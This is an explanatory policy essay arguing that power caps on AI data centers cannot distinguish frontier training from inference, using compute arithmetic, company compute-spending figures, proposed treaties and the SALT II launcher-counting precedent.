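# Why power caps cannot separate frontier AI training from inference

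## What a power cap limits, and what training and inference are

A power cap is a limit, in megawatts or gigawatts, on the electricity that AI data centers may draw at any moment. Some people who want to slow the development of advanced AI find such limits attractive, mainly because large data centers are hard to hide and their electricity use is easy to measure. A cap restricts how much computing the data centers can do in total, but not what the computing is for. The same megawatt can be used to train a more capable model or to answer users' questions.

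Suppose two data halls have the same chips and cooling, and each draws 100 megawatts (MW). That would have matched the largest data center of 2010, according to Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026); some sites can now draw 2,000 MW, or 2 gigawatts (GW). One company uses its hall for three months to train a new model, while the other uses its hall to serve a finished model to the public. A power cap treats the two halls the same. If a government worried about new models cuts the cap to 50 MW per hall, the company serving the public also loses half its capacity, although its work was not the government's concern. If that company later stops serving users and starts training, it breaks no limit. The two halls' power draw may well vary differently from second to second, but a cap limits only the level of the draw.

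### Training, inference and rollouts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is computation that changes the weights. Inference is running a model, whether or not its training is finished, to produce output without changing the weights.

Training a modern model begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction errors. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model produces attempts at a task, such as a proof or a computer program, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the training software changes the weights to favor the better ones. Each attempt is called a rollout. Producing a rollout is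 inference, because the weights don't change while the model writes it, but it is done as part of training and can take up a large share of an RL run's computing.

Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* describes training as large, infrequent runs and the everyday work of responding to users as the faster-growing load. The split between the two is uncertain. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, mention estimates that inference takes as much as 80–90% of the computing power used for AI. Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), a Chinese article on what would happen if the United States could not build data centers, puts the share at about two thirds for 2026. Either figure would change depending on whether rollouts are counted as training or inference.

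Chips bought for one of these jobs can usually do the others because all of them consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The unit for this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, and training takes about 6, because training adds a backward pass that works out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass needs more arithmetic and memory, but the arithmetic is of the same kind.

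Once installed, chips are not perfectly interchangeable between training and inference. Pre-training a large model ties thousands of chips into one calculation, so the links between them must be very fast, whereas a copy of a model that serves users may need only a handful of chips. A hall built for training can therefore switch to serving users fairly easily. A hall built cheaply for serving, with slow links, is poorly suited to pre-training, though it can still generate rollouts.

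### From megawatts to FLOP

A cap here means a limit on metered facility power, which is all the power drawn through the site's electricity meter, including power for cooling. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a paper on EU law, instead recommends measuring at the server level for energy reporting. The choice matters because, under a facility cap, an operator (the company or state that runs the data center) can run more chips within the same allowance by using less electricity for cooling.

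The conversion from power to computing takes three steps. A convenient starting point is the H100, the Nvidia chip behind many of the large models of 2023 and 2024. Assume that each chip, with its share of the server, the network and the cooling, accounts for 1.4 kilowatts (kW) at the meter. Assume also a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and a utilization of 40%, utilization being the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves. For the 100 MW hall this gives:

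- 100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 71,000 chips
- 71,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s × 7.8 million seconds (90 days) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

These inputs are rounded, and the 1.4 kW may be too low because it leaves little room for cooling and other losses. Around 30% of the power that flows into data centers is not used for AI, according to Nvidia figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to rebuild AI data centers* (2026). Tanner and colleagues similarly report that servers use about 60% of the electricity in data centers generally and around 75% in the larger ones optimized for AI. If the 1.4 kW covered only the chip, its server and its network, and 30% of the hall's power went to other uses, the hall would hold 50,000 chips and the 90-day total would fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still the same order of magnitude.

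The same calculation can be done for a more recent chip. Nvidia's racks of 72 chips need around 150 kW each, the Los Angeles Times reports. If 30% of the hall's power goes elsewhere, the remaining 70 MW can run about 467 racks, or 33,600 chips. Assuming a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, in the same 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 figure, and 40% utilization as before, the hall performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is roughly two thirds more computing than an H100 hall would do with the same total power and the same 30% loss. Racks of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, will eventually need around 300 kW, so the hall could power only half as many, and the operator would gain computing only if each rack did more than twice the work of the one it replaced.

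Two of the assumptions, numerical precision and utilization, matter more than they appear to. Chips work faster on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers than on 16-bit numbers, so a FLOP total means little without the number format. Forty percent utilization is reasonable for a well-run training job. A model answering users writes one token at a time, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while data arrives from memory, so the serving hall will usually perform fewer FLOP per unit of electricity than the training hall.

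For a hypothetical model that uses a trillion weights on every token, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 10¹² FLOP per token of training, so the hall's 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over ninety days would be enough to train on about 37 trillion tokens. Inference takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so the same compute would produce up to 110 trillion tokens of output, though fewer in practice because utilization is lower. Those tokens could be answers for customers or rollouts for the next model, and the electricity allowance and the conversion are the same in either case.

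### A limit on a rate and a limit on a total

Megawatts measure a rate, so a 100 MW cap limits how fast a data hall can compute but not how long it runs. A threshold in FLOP per training run sets a total amount of computation, regardless of how quickly the operator reaches it.

The H100 hall reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 41 days and 10²⁷ in a little over 13 months. A power cap only makes the larger run take longer, though the delay can be long enough to amount to a prohibition. Tanner and colleagues report an estimate by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that training a single frontier model will require 5 GW by 2027. If such a run lasted 90 days, an operator limited to one 100 MW hall with equally efficient chips would need 4,500 days, more than twelve years, and would presumably not attempt it.

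A national power cap works very differently from a cap on each site, even when both use the same unit. Anthropic expects the United States to need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. A cap at that level would leave ample room for a 5 GW frontier training run, which would use a tenth of the allowance. A frontier run is one large enough to produce a model about as capable as the best existing ones, or more capable. Whether the run went ahead would depend on how operators shared out the rest of the allowance.

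A limit on a training run's total computation can rule out a run of a given size, regardless of speed, but it doesn't limit how many smaller runs an operator carries out or how many users a finished model serves. Unlike a megawatt limit, it also requires someone to define where a run begins and ends, and whether the rollouts generated during reinforcement learning count toward the total.

### How far anyone has proposed a power cap

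The detailed treaty drafts on AI safety limit computing rather than electricity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would ban developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training while people keep access to current AI applications. Doing both requires a way to tell training from inference.

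Power appears in the literature on verification as a source of evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the energy consumption of AI chips among the things an outside party could track, along with the number of chips and their computing capability. Tanner and colleagues note that neither of two broader UN agreements, the Global Digital Compact and the Pact for the Future, creates an energy cap specific to AI.

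The closest proposal to a power cap for safety comes from the investor Albert Wenger. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, published on his blog Continuations before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September 2026, he proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. He argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, depends heavily on massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse agreement would bring a significant delay.

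For verification, he borrows from nuclear arms control. Countries would declare data centers of a gigawatt or more, as they declare nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thinks these data centers are easier to find than enrichment plants because their power and heat show from space. An accounting system would track processors and memory as inspectors track fissile material, and a new inspection body would visit the sites. Other countries could join and might be allowed to build more to serve their own populations.

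Wenger's post only sketches a treaty. It does not specify a number of gigawatts or say what may run in existing centers. The gigawatt threshold is also high. On the H100 arithmetic, a 900 MW site just below it could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so the chip accounting would have to cover what the declarations miss. A full treaty would need to set the number, divide it between countries and specify where the meters go, and no known draft does this in megawatts.

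U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. His office presented the bill in March 2026, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, as a pause in AI development to protect humanity.

The bill's megawatt figure only helps decide which sites the freeze covers. A site qualifies if its operator uses it for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale. It also qualifies if its capacity exceeds 20 MW and it has either liquid cooling or racks that can take 20 kW or more. An existing center could keep drawing as much power as it does today. In one respect the bill is stricter than a power cap, since its ban on upgrading would plausibly stop an operator from swapping old racks for more efficient ones, which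 a cap would allow. Like a cap, though, the bill does not distinguish training from inference, because its definition covers both development and operation.

A nationwide freeze on data-center construction, if it held, would eventually act as a rough power cap. Korolov (2026) reported in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that many jurisdictions around the world already had such moratoriums by August 2026. Huxiu considers the extreme case for the United States, in which every planned project stops and only those already under construction go ahead. Total data-center capacity, for AI and everything else, would then level off at about 120 to 150 GW around 2028, roughly 2 to 2.5 times today's. This estimate is rough, and it relies on pipeline counts that differ widely between sources. The article also concludes that once power stops growing, operators must either ration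 users to protect training or slow the next model to keep serving users, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Critics of power caps object that the caps restrict useful services as much as frontier training and let the operator cut those services to keep training. Defenders reply that an operator gains nothing by relabeling training as inference when the limit covers all computing, whereas a rule that limits only training encourages relabeling.

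## The case that a power cap hits the wrong target

The most general objection to power caps comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, in its report *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*. ITIF calls bans and caps blunt responses and complains that policy too often targets the scale of AI rather than its effects. It considers electricity use a problem only when it causes concrete harm, such as higher household bills or a less reliable grid. It adds that total consumption does not show how much useful work the electricity did.

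ITIF is writing about the grid rather than dangerous models, and its remedy doesn't help much with the latter. It wants US agencies to develop measures of energy per unit of work, such as tokens per joule. A regulator could use these to see how efficiently a data hall produces tokens, but not whether the tokens go to customers or to a model in training. ITIF's objection still applies to a government that limits megawatts because it fears new models, since power use is only loosely connected to that danger.

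Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), who work with the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, raise a similar objection in the context of AI safety. Their paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, responds to a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to slow it deliberately if necessary. Fist and colleagues take the risks seriously, but they worry that a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers. They argue that a ban would slow AI research but also prevent people from using the additional computing to solve other problems.

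### What a cap costs ordinary users

A national cap would fall largely on companies that don't train frontier models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, finds that the leading frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI computing. OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, and Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own about a third of the world total, but they divide it between frontier AI, cloud services and other internal work. Epoch doubts that the two labs use even half of their parent companies' computing.

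The shortage also wouldn't necessarily fall on everyone equally. If operators can rent out their capacity, the companies with the most money will get the most of it. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, even though it costs significantly more than the compute the company buys under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion. Under a tight national cap, a hospital or a small software company would have to bid against such buyers for the same megawatts.

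How much users would lose depends on how quickly chips improve. Huxiu reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that global token consumption will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030. One reason is the spread of agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. The same article cites a Gartner estimate that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chat. If the power available for serving users stayed fixed while tokens per watt doubled every year, output would grow 16-fold in four years, a third less than the forecast.

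That rough estimate suggests that a freeze would leave people with much more AI than they have today, but considerably less than they would otherwise get. A deep cut in existing capacity would be far more disruptive, because better chips would not arrive in time to make up for it.

### Moving power from users to training

An operator whose power is frozen at 1 GW might use 300 MW for its largest training run, 600 MW for serving users and 100 MW for everything else, including research experiments. If it shuts down the service, it can give the run 900 MW, three times as much, and still draw 1 GW. On the H100 arithmetic, a 90-day run would grow from about 6.6 × 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even cutting the service by a third would free 200 MW and make the run two thirds larger.

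Lowering the cap can hurt users badly before it affects the run. Under a 500 MW cap, the operator could keep the 300 MW run and the 100 MW of other work, and cut the service from 600 MW to 100 MW. Users would lose five sixths of their capacity while the run that worried the government continued unchanged. The operator might well choose to share the cut more evenly, but the cap doesn't require it to.

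Companies treat their computing as something they can shift between uses. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. It is securing up to 5 GW of new capacity from Amazon "to train and run Claude", without dividing it between the two. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company warns investors that if it allocates its compute badly, it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately.

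Companies can also rent capacity to one another. In 2026, SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, agreed to give Anthropic access to more than 300 MW and roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus 1 site, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026). The deal covers both training and inference. A cap on the site's power would not have prevented it, because the chips draw on the same allowance whoever rents them.

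Colossus 1 also points to a weakness in the reallocation example. The site contains several generations of chips, and in a large training run the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones at every step. Tom's Hardware reports that this made the site inefficient for training Grok but still usable for inference. If the 600 MW of serving capacity consisted of sites like this, the operator might not be able to add them all to one pre-training run.

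### Running for longer

An operator can also enlarge a run by letting it continue for longer, which doesn't affect its users. On the H100 arithmetic, 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 455 MW for 90 days, or about 114 MW for a year. The operator with the 1 GW cap could keep its run at 300 MW for 270 days and do as much computing as it would with 900 MW in 90 days.

Developers have used longer training runs to get by with smaller clusters before. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training computing as GPT-3, but OpenAI's cluster had only six times the throughput, according to a 2024 Institute for Progress report on American AI infrastructure. OpenAI made up the difference by training GPT-4 for 95 days, compared with 15 for GPT-3, and by making better use of the chips.

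The Institute puts the longest worthwhile training run at around 14 months, beyond which a developer would do better to start later with better hardware and software. Competition also discourages long runs, because a rival with more throughput can bring its model to market sooner. A cap that applied equally to all rivals would weaken that pressure, but developers would still have reason to wait for newer chips, which do more with the same power.

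If a training run can last at most 14 months, an operator can cut the power for a 90-day run by almost four fifths by stretching it to that limit, which delays the finished model by about 11 months. People who want a cap to gain time would count that delay as a partial success, even though the model eventually gets all the computing its developer planned.

### How AI companies divide their computing

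In the example, most of the power goes to serving users, which fits forecasts for the whole industry. Deloitte, as reported by Huxiu, estimates that inference made up about a third of all AI computing in 2023 and half in 2025, and forecasts two thirds for 2026. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) reports more cautiously that many expect inference to use roughly as much computing and energy as training, or more, in the coming years.

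The companies that train frontier models divide their computing quite differently. The best public figures are shares of spending on compute, and they cover OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI based the OpenAI figures on press reports, and Tom's Hardware based the Anthropic figures on the prospectus for the company's planned share sale.

| Company and period | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use | Final training runs alone | Source |
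|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% | about 74% | about 7% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% | at least 52% | undisclosed | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at least 66% | undisclosed | Tom's Hardware |

The OpenAI percentages are based on about $1.8 billion for inference and about $5 billion for research and development (R&D), of which about $500 million was for final training runs. The R&D total is uncertain. The press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure spread costs over several years, which is presumably why Epoch AI's total is higher. Epoch assumes that inference took about 40% of OpenAI's compute in the period after GPT-5's release in 2025.

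Anthropic's figures also have gaps. The part missing from each row is free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimated at no more than $640 million out of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The R&D category includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is inference, so not all of the 66% is training. Anthropic also did not entirely choose the low share for customers, since it reports that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

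A final training run produces the model a company releases. It usually follows many smaller experiments, tests of ideas and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D spending when they went public. Final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

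Denain and Wu calculated the Chinese figures by converting estimates of each model's training FLOP into dollars, using ranges for chip utilization and hourly chip prices. The results are uncertain, especially for MiniMax. One of its video models, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the estimated training compute, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12%.

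Denain and Wu also caution that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. For a power cap, spending may be the more useful measure, because it roughly follows how many hours a company occupies chips, and an inefficiently used chip still draws power.

The example's 300 MW run, lasting 90 days, would use about 7% of a 1 GW operator's allowance over a year. That is realistic, since OpenAI's final runs took the same share in 2024, although OpenAI's figure covers several models. But the example leaves too little for research to be realistic. A company like Anthropic would get most of the capacity for a bigger run from its experiments, and it could enlarge the run considerably before taking any from its customers.

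That would have a downside too, because companies use experiments to decide which large runs are worth doing. A bigger final run isn't always the better investment. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A regulator tracking only the power used by the largest run would have seen a decline.

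### When a cap does restrict training

The main obstacle to a private company cutting off its users is that they pay for everything else it does. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve paying customers, an average of nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of that compute. If Anthropic had halved its paid service throughout the third quarter and its revenue had fallen by half, it would have lost about $8.5 billion, almost as much as it spent on all compute in the first half of the year.

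These are averages, and a company would first cut off the users who bring in the least revenue, starting with free users, whose loss costs it no revenue directly. Paying customers have some protection, but only while investors and managers care about current revenue. A company convinced that its next model would decide the AI race might accept a year of much lower revenue, and a state running its own project may not need the revenue.

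A cap is certain to restrict a run only if it is below the power the run needs, and even then the operator can spread the run over a longer period. The 300 MW run in the example could proceed at full speed under any cap above 300 MW if the operator stopped all its other work. Under a lower cap the run would slow down, but it would take more than 14 months only if the cap were below about 63 MW. A government that relied on the meter alone would therefore have to remove almost 94% of the operator's power to rule out a run of this size.

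A power cap could stop future runs more easily than today's. In 2025, Anthropic expected a single training run to use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. (Tanner and colleagues date the 5 GW run to 2027, which is a year too early.) If the larger run would take 90 days at 5 GW, it would take 450 days, or nearly 15 months, at 1 GW with equally efficient chips, and the operator could run nothing else in the meantime. A cap of 1 GW per operator would not affect today's 300 MW run but would make the 5 GW run very unattractive.

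A national cap would not have this effect if set at the 50 GW that Anthropic expected the country to need by 2028, because frontier training would use only 20 to 25 GW of that.

### Who would get the power in a shortage

A government with a power cap might still try to protect training from it. In its 2024 report, the Institute for Progress expected AI's demand for power to outgrow new American generation, and said US policymakers might reserve new capacity for training rather than inference. The aim would be to keep the development of advanced AI, which the Institute called strategically critical, inside the country. The Institute itself preferred building more power plants.

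Anthropic came closer to asking for such treatment in *Build AI in America*. It proposed that the government offer federal land for large training sites, speed up the transmission lines that supply them, and if necessary require utilities to connect projects critical to national security. It made separate proposals for the data centers that serve users around the country. None of these proposals would take power away from inference, and many would help both training and inference, but they show which sites the government might put first if it had to choose.

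Suppose the United States had reached Anthropic's 50 GW and then cut the total to 30 GW out of concern about frontier AI. If officials protected the 20 to 25 GW for frontier training for national security reasons, everything else would have to shrink from 25–30 GW to 5–10 GW. This would cut the country's use of AI by two thirds or more without slowing the development of new models.

Fist and colleagues want to push the split the other way. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to inference and new applications, or to work that makes AI models safer and society better able to withstand misuse. Fist and colleagues also recommend more electrical capacity and easier construction of data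 centers, which puts them at odds with supporters of a cap. They make the same proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion.

This matches the danger better than a power cap does, but it is much harder to enforce. A power cap requires little more than a reliable meter. Here, somebody has to set the thresholds, which Fist and colleagues leave to later analysis, and somebody has to check what a company's chips are doing. Six of their 23 recommendations concern the technology for such checks, including building a fully verifiable data center.

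### Whether a cap still slows every run

Defenders of a cap can concede that operators will shift power toward training and still argue that the cap slows the growth of training runs. Runs have grown partly because developers have given them more electricity, and a cap would eventually stop that increase.

Huxiu roughly estimates the slowdown that would follow a freeze on the American build-out. Its scenario assumes that projects not yet under construction are halted, chips remain available, and no computing moves abroad. Training would continue normally until 2027, because the necessary sites exist or are nearly finished. The first models affected would be those of 2028 to 2030, which would need several gigawatts each.

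Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In the Epoch AI data that Huxiu cites, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 4 to 5 times a year, while the power used has grown 2.2 to 2.9 times. The remaining factor of about 2 comes mainly from chips that do more work per watt. Better algorithms contribute another factor of about 3, so effective compute normally grows 12 to 15 times a year. With no additional power, growth from chips and algorithms alone would be 2 × 3, or about 6 times a year.

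Sixfold growth a year is still very fast, and the figure depends on certain assumptions and is not a forecast. It assumes that the power for training stays constant, which fits poorly with Huxiu's expectation that training and inference will compete for every megawatt once total power stops growing. If training takes some power from inference, training runs will grow faster than sixfold a year.

Operators can keep enlarging training runs under a power cap only for so long. When the operator in the example triples its run from 300 to 900 MW, it gains as much power as it would from 12 to 17 months of growth at the usual rate, but it then has no power left to take from users. Lengthening runs also helps only once. The Institute for Progress estimated that longer training and better utilization together could make up for at most about 18 months of growth in training computing. A freeze may therefore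 not slow the largest runs for a year or more, as critics say, but defenders are right that it eventually will if it lasts and the operator can't rent capacity elsewhere.

A power cap restricts users at once and the largest training runs only later. Whether it restricts those runs soon enough depends on when one expects dangerous models. Someone who expects them within two years has little reason to accept the cap, while someone who expects them in ten could reasonably see the early reallocation away from users as a temporary loss.

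The other questionable assumption is that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace. Companies find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and at OpenAI and Anthropic, research and training already take most of the computing power. A freeze would make experiments compete for that power with the largest training run as well as with users. An operator that cut experiments to protect the run would get its next model on time but learn less about how to build the one after that.

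## The case that a limit on total power is harder to evade

Suppose a government limits only training, to avoid restricting users. An operator with 1 GW may use at most 300 MW for training and the rest however it likes. If it wants to train on 500 MW, it can declare 200 MW of that training as inference. The verifier, the outside party that checks whether the operator keeps to the limit, will find 300 MW of declared training and what looks like heavy customer use. It can't detect the false declaration unless it can see what the chips are doing.

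A limit on total power removes the reason to declare training as inference. Under a 300 MW limit on training alone, an operator that falsely declares 200 MW of training as inference gains 200 MW of forbidden training. Under a 1,000 MW cap on training and inference combined, the same false declaration gives the operator no extra power, because it leaves the total unchanged.

The difference also affects how good the verifier has to be. Suppose cheating is worth v to the operator, the verifier catches it with probability p, and an operator who is caught loses v and pays a fine f. The operator gains on average by cheating whenever (1 − p)v is greater than pf. If the verifier catches one false label in ten, the fine must be at least 9v to deter cheating. Under a power cap, the operator gains nothing from a false label, so the verifier doesn't need to catch any.

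Critics can fairly answer that the cap makes relabeling pointless only by permitting what the government wanted to prevent, since the operator can openly train on 500 MW, or on all 1,000. Defenders would say that an unenforceable training limit permits this too, and without any upper bound, because an operator that keeps adding power can keep adding mislabeled training. Which rule is better therefore depends largely on how well a verifier can detect training. The training limit is better if detection is good, but if detection is poor, the cap at least guarantees that training never exceeds the total.

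Wenger comes close to this position on Continuations, where he calls for a "coarse but verifiable" agreement on gigawatts, but he doesn't discuss relabeling. The argument here is a reconstruction of what a defender of caps could say.

### What the verifier no longer needs to see

Verifying rules about how AI developers use their chips requires a lot of inside knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes most of the problem as identifying which models, data and code an operator used, so that a verifier can test them. The paper divides this work into four checks. A power cap that covers every data center would need only the last check in full.

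| Check | Rule on training | Power cap on all data centers |
|---|---|---|
| The declared computing really produced the declared models and outputs | needed | not needed |
| The declared models, data and code have the required properties | needed | not needed |
| Known data centers have accounted for all their computing | needed, job by job | total power only |
| Nobody has hidden data centers or large collections of chips | needed | needed |

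A power cap takes less work to check than one of the methods that Baker and colleagues consider. In that method, sensors such as power meters would estimate how much computing a data center does in total. Separate chips that both sides trust would then repeat parts of the declared work, to check that the declarations are true and add up to the total. Checking a power cap requires the meters, but nobody has to repeat any of the computing.

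The repetition is the hard part because it requires a data center secure enough that neither side fears leaks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order" and conclude that verifying the absence of a large training run looks difficult overall. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run, but they expect states could get around the technical methods until there has been substantial research and testing.

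A company's weights and code are among its most valuable secrets, and its customers' messages may be confidential. States would be at least as protective of a military project. Inspectors could check a power cap without access to any of this. They would still need access to the site, because a meter on the grid connection misses electricity from gas turbines or batteries behind it. They would have to find every source of supply, seal the meters and come back to check the seals, which is intrusive but reveals little about the models.

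### The counting rule in SALT II

Arms negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that a single missile can send to separate targets. They could count missile silos by satellite, but it was much harder to determine how many warheads each missile carried.

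The second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT II, dealt with this by counting launchers and missiles by type. Under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), if either country had developed and tested a launcher for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, except those used for tests and training. Similarly, once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, all missiles of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the country had also tested it with one. This mattered because the Soviet Union had tested all three of its MIRVed land-based types, which Americans called the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, with both single and multiple warheads, according to the National Academies' reprint of the treaty.

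The rule left a difficult case at two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In his 1976 *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fred Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the fields had 180 launchers, all of the type associated with the SS-19. American intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which the negotiators treated as a non-MIRV missile, but there was "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators said that more than half of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs. They accepted the type rule elsewhere but wanted these two fields treated as a special case.

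President Jimmy Carter insisted in September 1977 that all the launchers at both fields count. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the American doubts "artificially contrived", because MIRV launchers had distinctive features that American satellites and other remote sensors could observe. He still agreed to count every launcher at the two fields toward a limit of 820 land-based MIRV launchers, a decision he described as "quite painful". The final treaty names both fields and counts all their launchers.

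### What over-counting cost and what it bought

The Soviet side took most of the direct loss. If its account of the mix was true, at least 91 of the 180 launchers held missiles without MIRVs but still counted toward the limit of 820, using up about 11% of the Soviet allowance. The Americans also gave something up, because Gromyko tied his concession to Carter's assurance that the treaty would not separately restrict how many of the Soviet Union's very large missiles could carry MIRVs.

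In return, the United States no longer had to find out what was in the silos. The Soviet Union could not get around the limit by passing off SS-19s as SS-11s, because both counted the same. The two countries could check compliance without inspectors on the ground, using what the treaty called national technical means, mostly satellites and other remote sensors.

In a February 1978 report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), the chief US negotiator, Paul Warnke, accepted that some cheating on SALT might go undetected. His test was whether the United States would detect, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance, and he judged that it would. By that standard, a power cap could tolerate errors of a few megawatts at each site, as long as they didn't add up to enough power for a frontier training run.

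As the Reagan administration prepared for the next round of talks, the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained why it made sense to count launchers rather than missiles. If a treaty reduced the number of missiles but left their launchers in place, a country could secretly put extra missiles back into the silos unless there were inspections or some new means of verification. A power cap similarly limits the capacity of a data hall, regardless of what is running in it.

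The precedent is still only partly reassuring. Neither country ratified SALT II, although both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The comparison also fails in an important way, because a data center's use can change much faster than a silo's contents. Replacing an SS-11 with an SS-19 means lifting one large missile out of the ground and lowering another in, while an operator can switch a data hall from answering users to training by loading different software.

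An operator can switch a data hall from serving users to training at any time, provided its network is fast enough. This makes a type rule more attractive for data centers, because an inspector who finds a hall serving users one day learns little about what it will do the next. But it also means that over-counting data halls gives much less security than over-counting silos did, because a silo with an old missile in it was a somewhat smaller threat for as long as the missile stayed there.

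A government therefore has to set a power cap at a level it could accept if every megawatt went to training. Similarly, the Americans negotiated a limit of 820 Soviet launchers that they could accept if every one carried MIRVs. A national cap of 50 GW would be too high for anyone who considers a 5 GW training run dangerous. A cap low enough to rule out such a run would leave very little power for serving users.

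The over-count would also be far larger under a power cap. At the two missile fields, it used up about a ninth of the Soviet allowance. Deloitte estimates that inference makes up half or more of all AI computing, and a power cap treats all of it as potential training. Wenger would dispute how much harm this would do. He argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so a slowdown would give them time to catch up. That is plausible for many companies, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that demand consistently exceeds its available compute.

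### Inference as a danger in its own right

Over-counting is less of a drawback if inference is itself dangerous. A cap that restricts inference then addresses a second important risk, which a rule covering only training would miss.

An operator that has trained a capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. On the H100 arithmetic, the 100 MW hall could produce about 14 million tokens per second from a model with a trillion weights if it ran as efficiently as in training. Inference is usually much less efficient. At an assumed tenth of that rate, or 1.4 million tokens per second, the hall could run 28,000 copies at once, each writing 50 tokens per second. An operator that finishes a 300 MW training run and uses the same power to run the new model could have 84,000 copies running continuously.

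Those copies could answer customers' questions, but they could also write code for the next model, design and analyze experiments, or search other people's software for weaknesses. The July 2026 open letter from AI company employees and Wenger's proposal both address AI research of this kind. None of this work requires changing any weights, so a limit on training would not restrict it, however many copies were involved.

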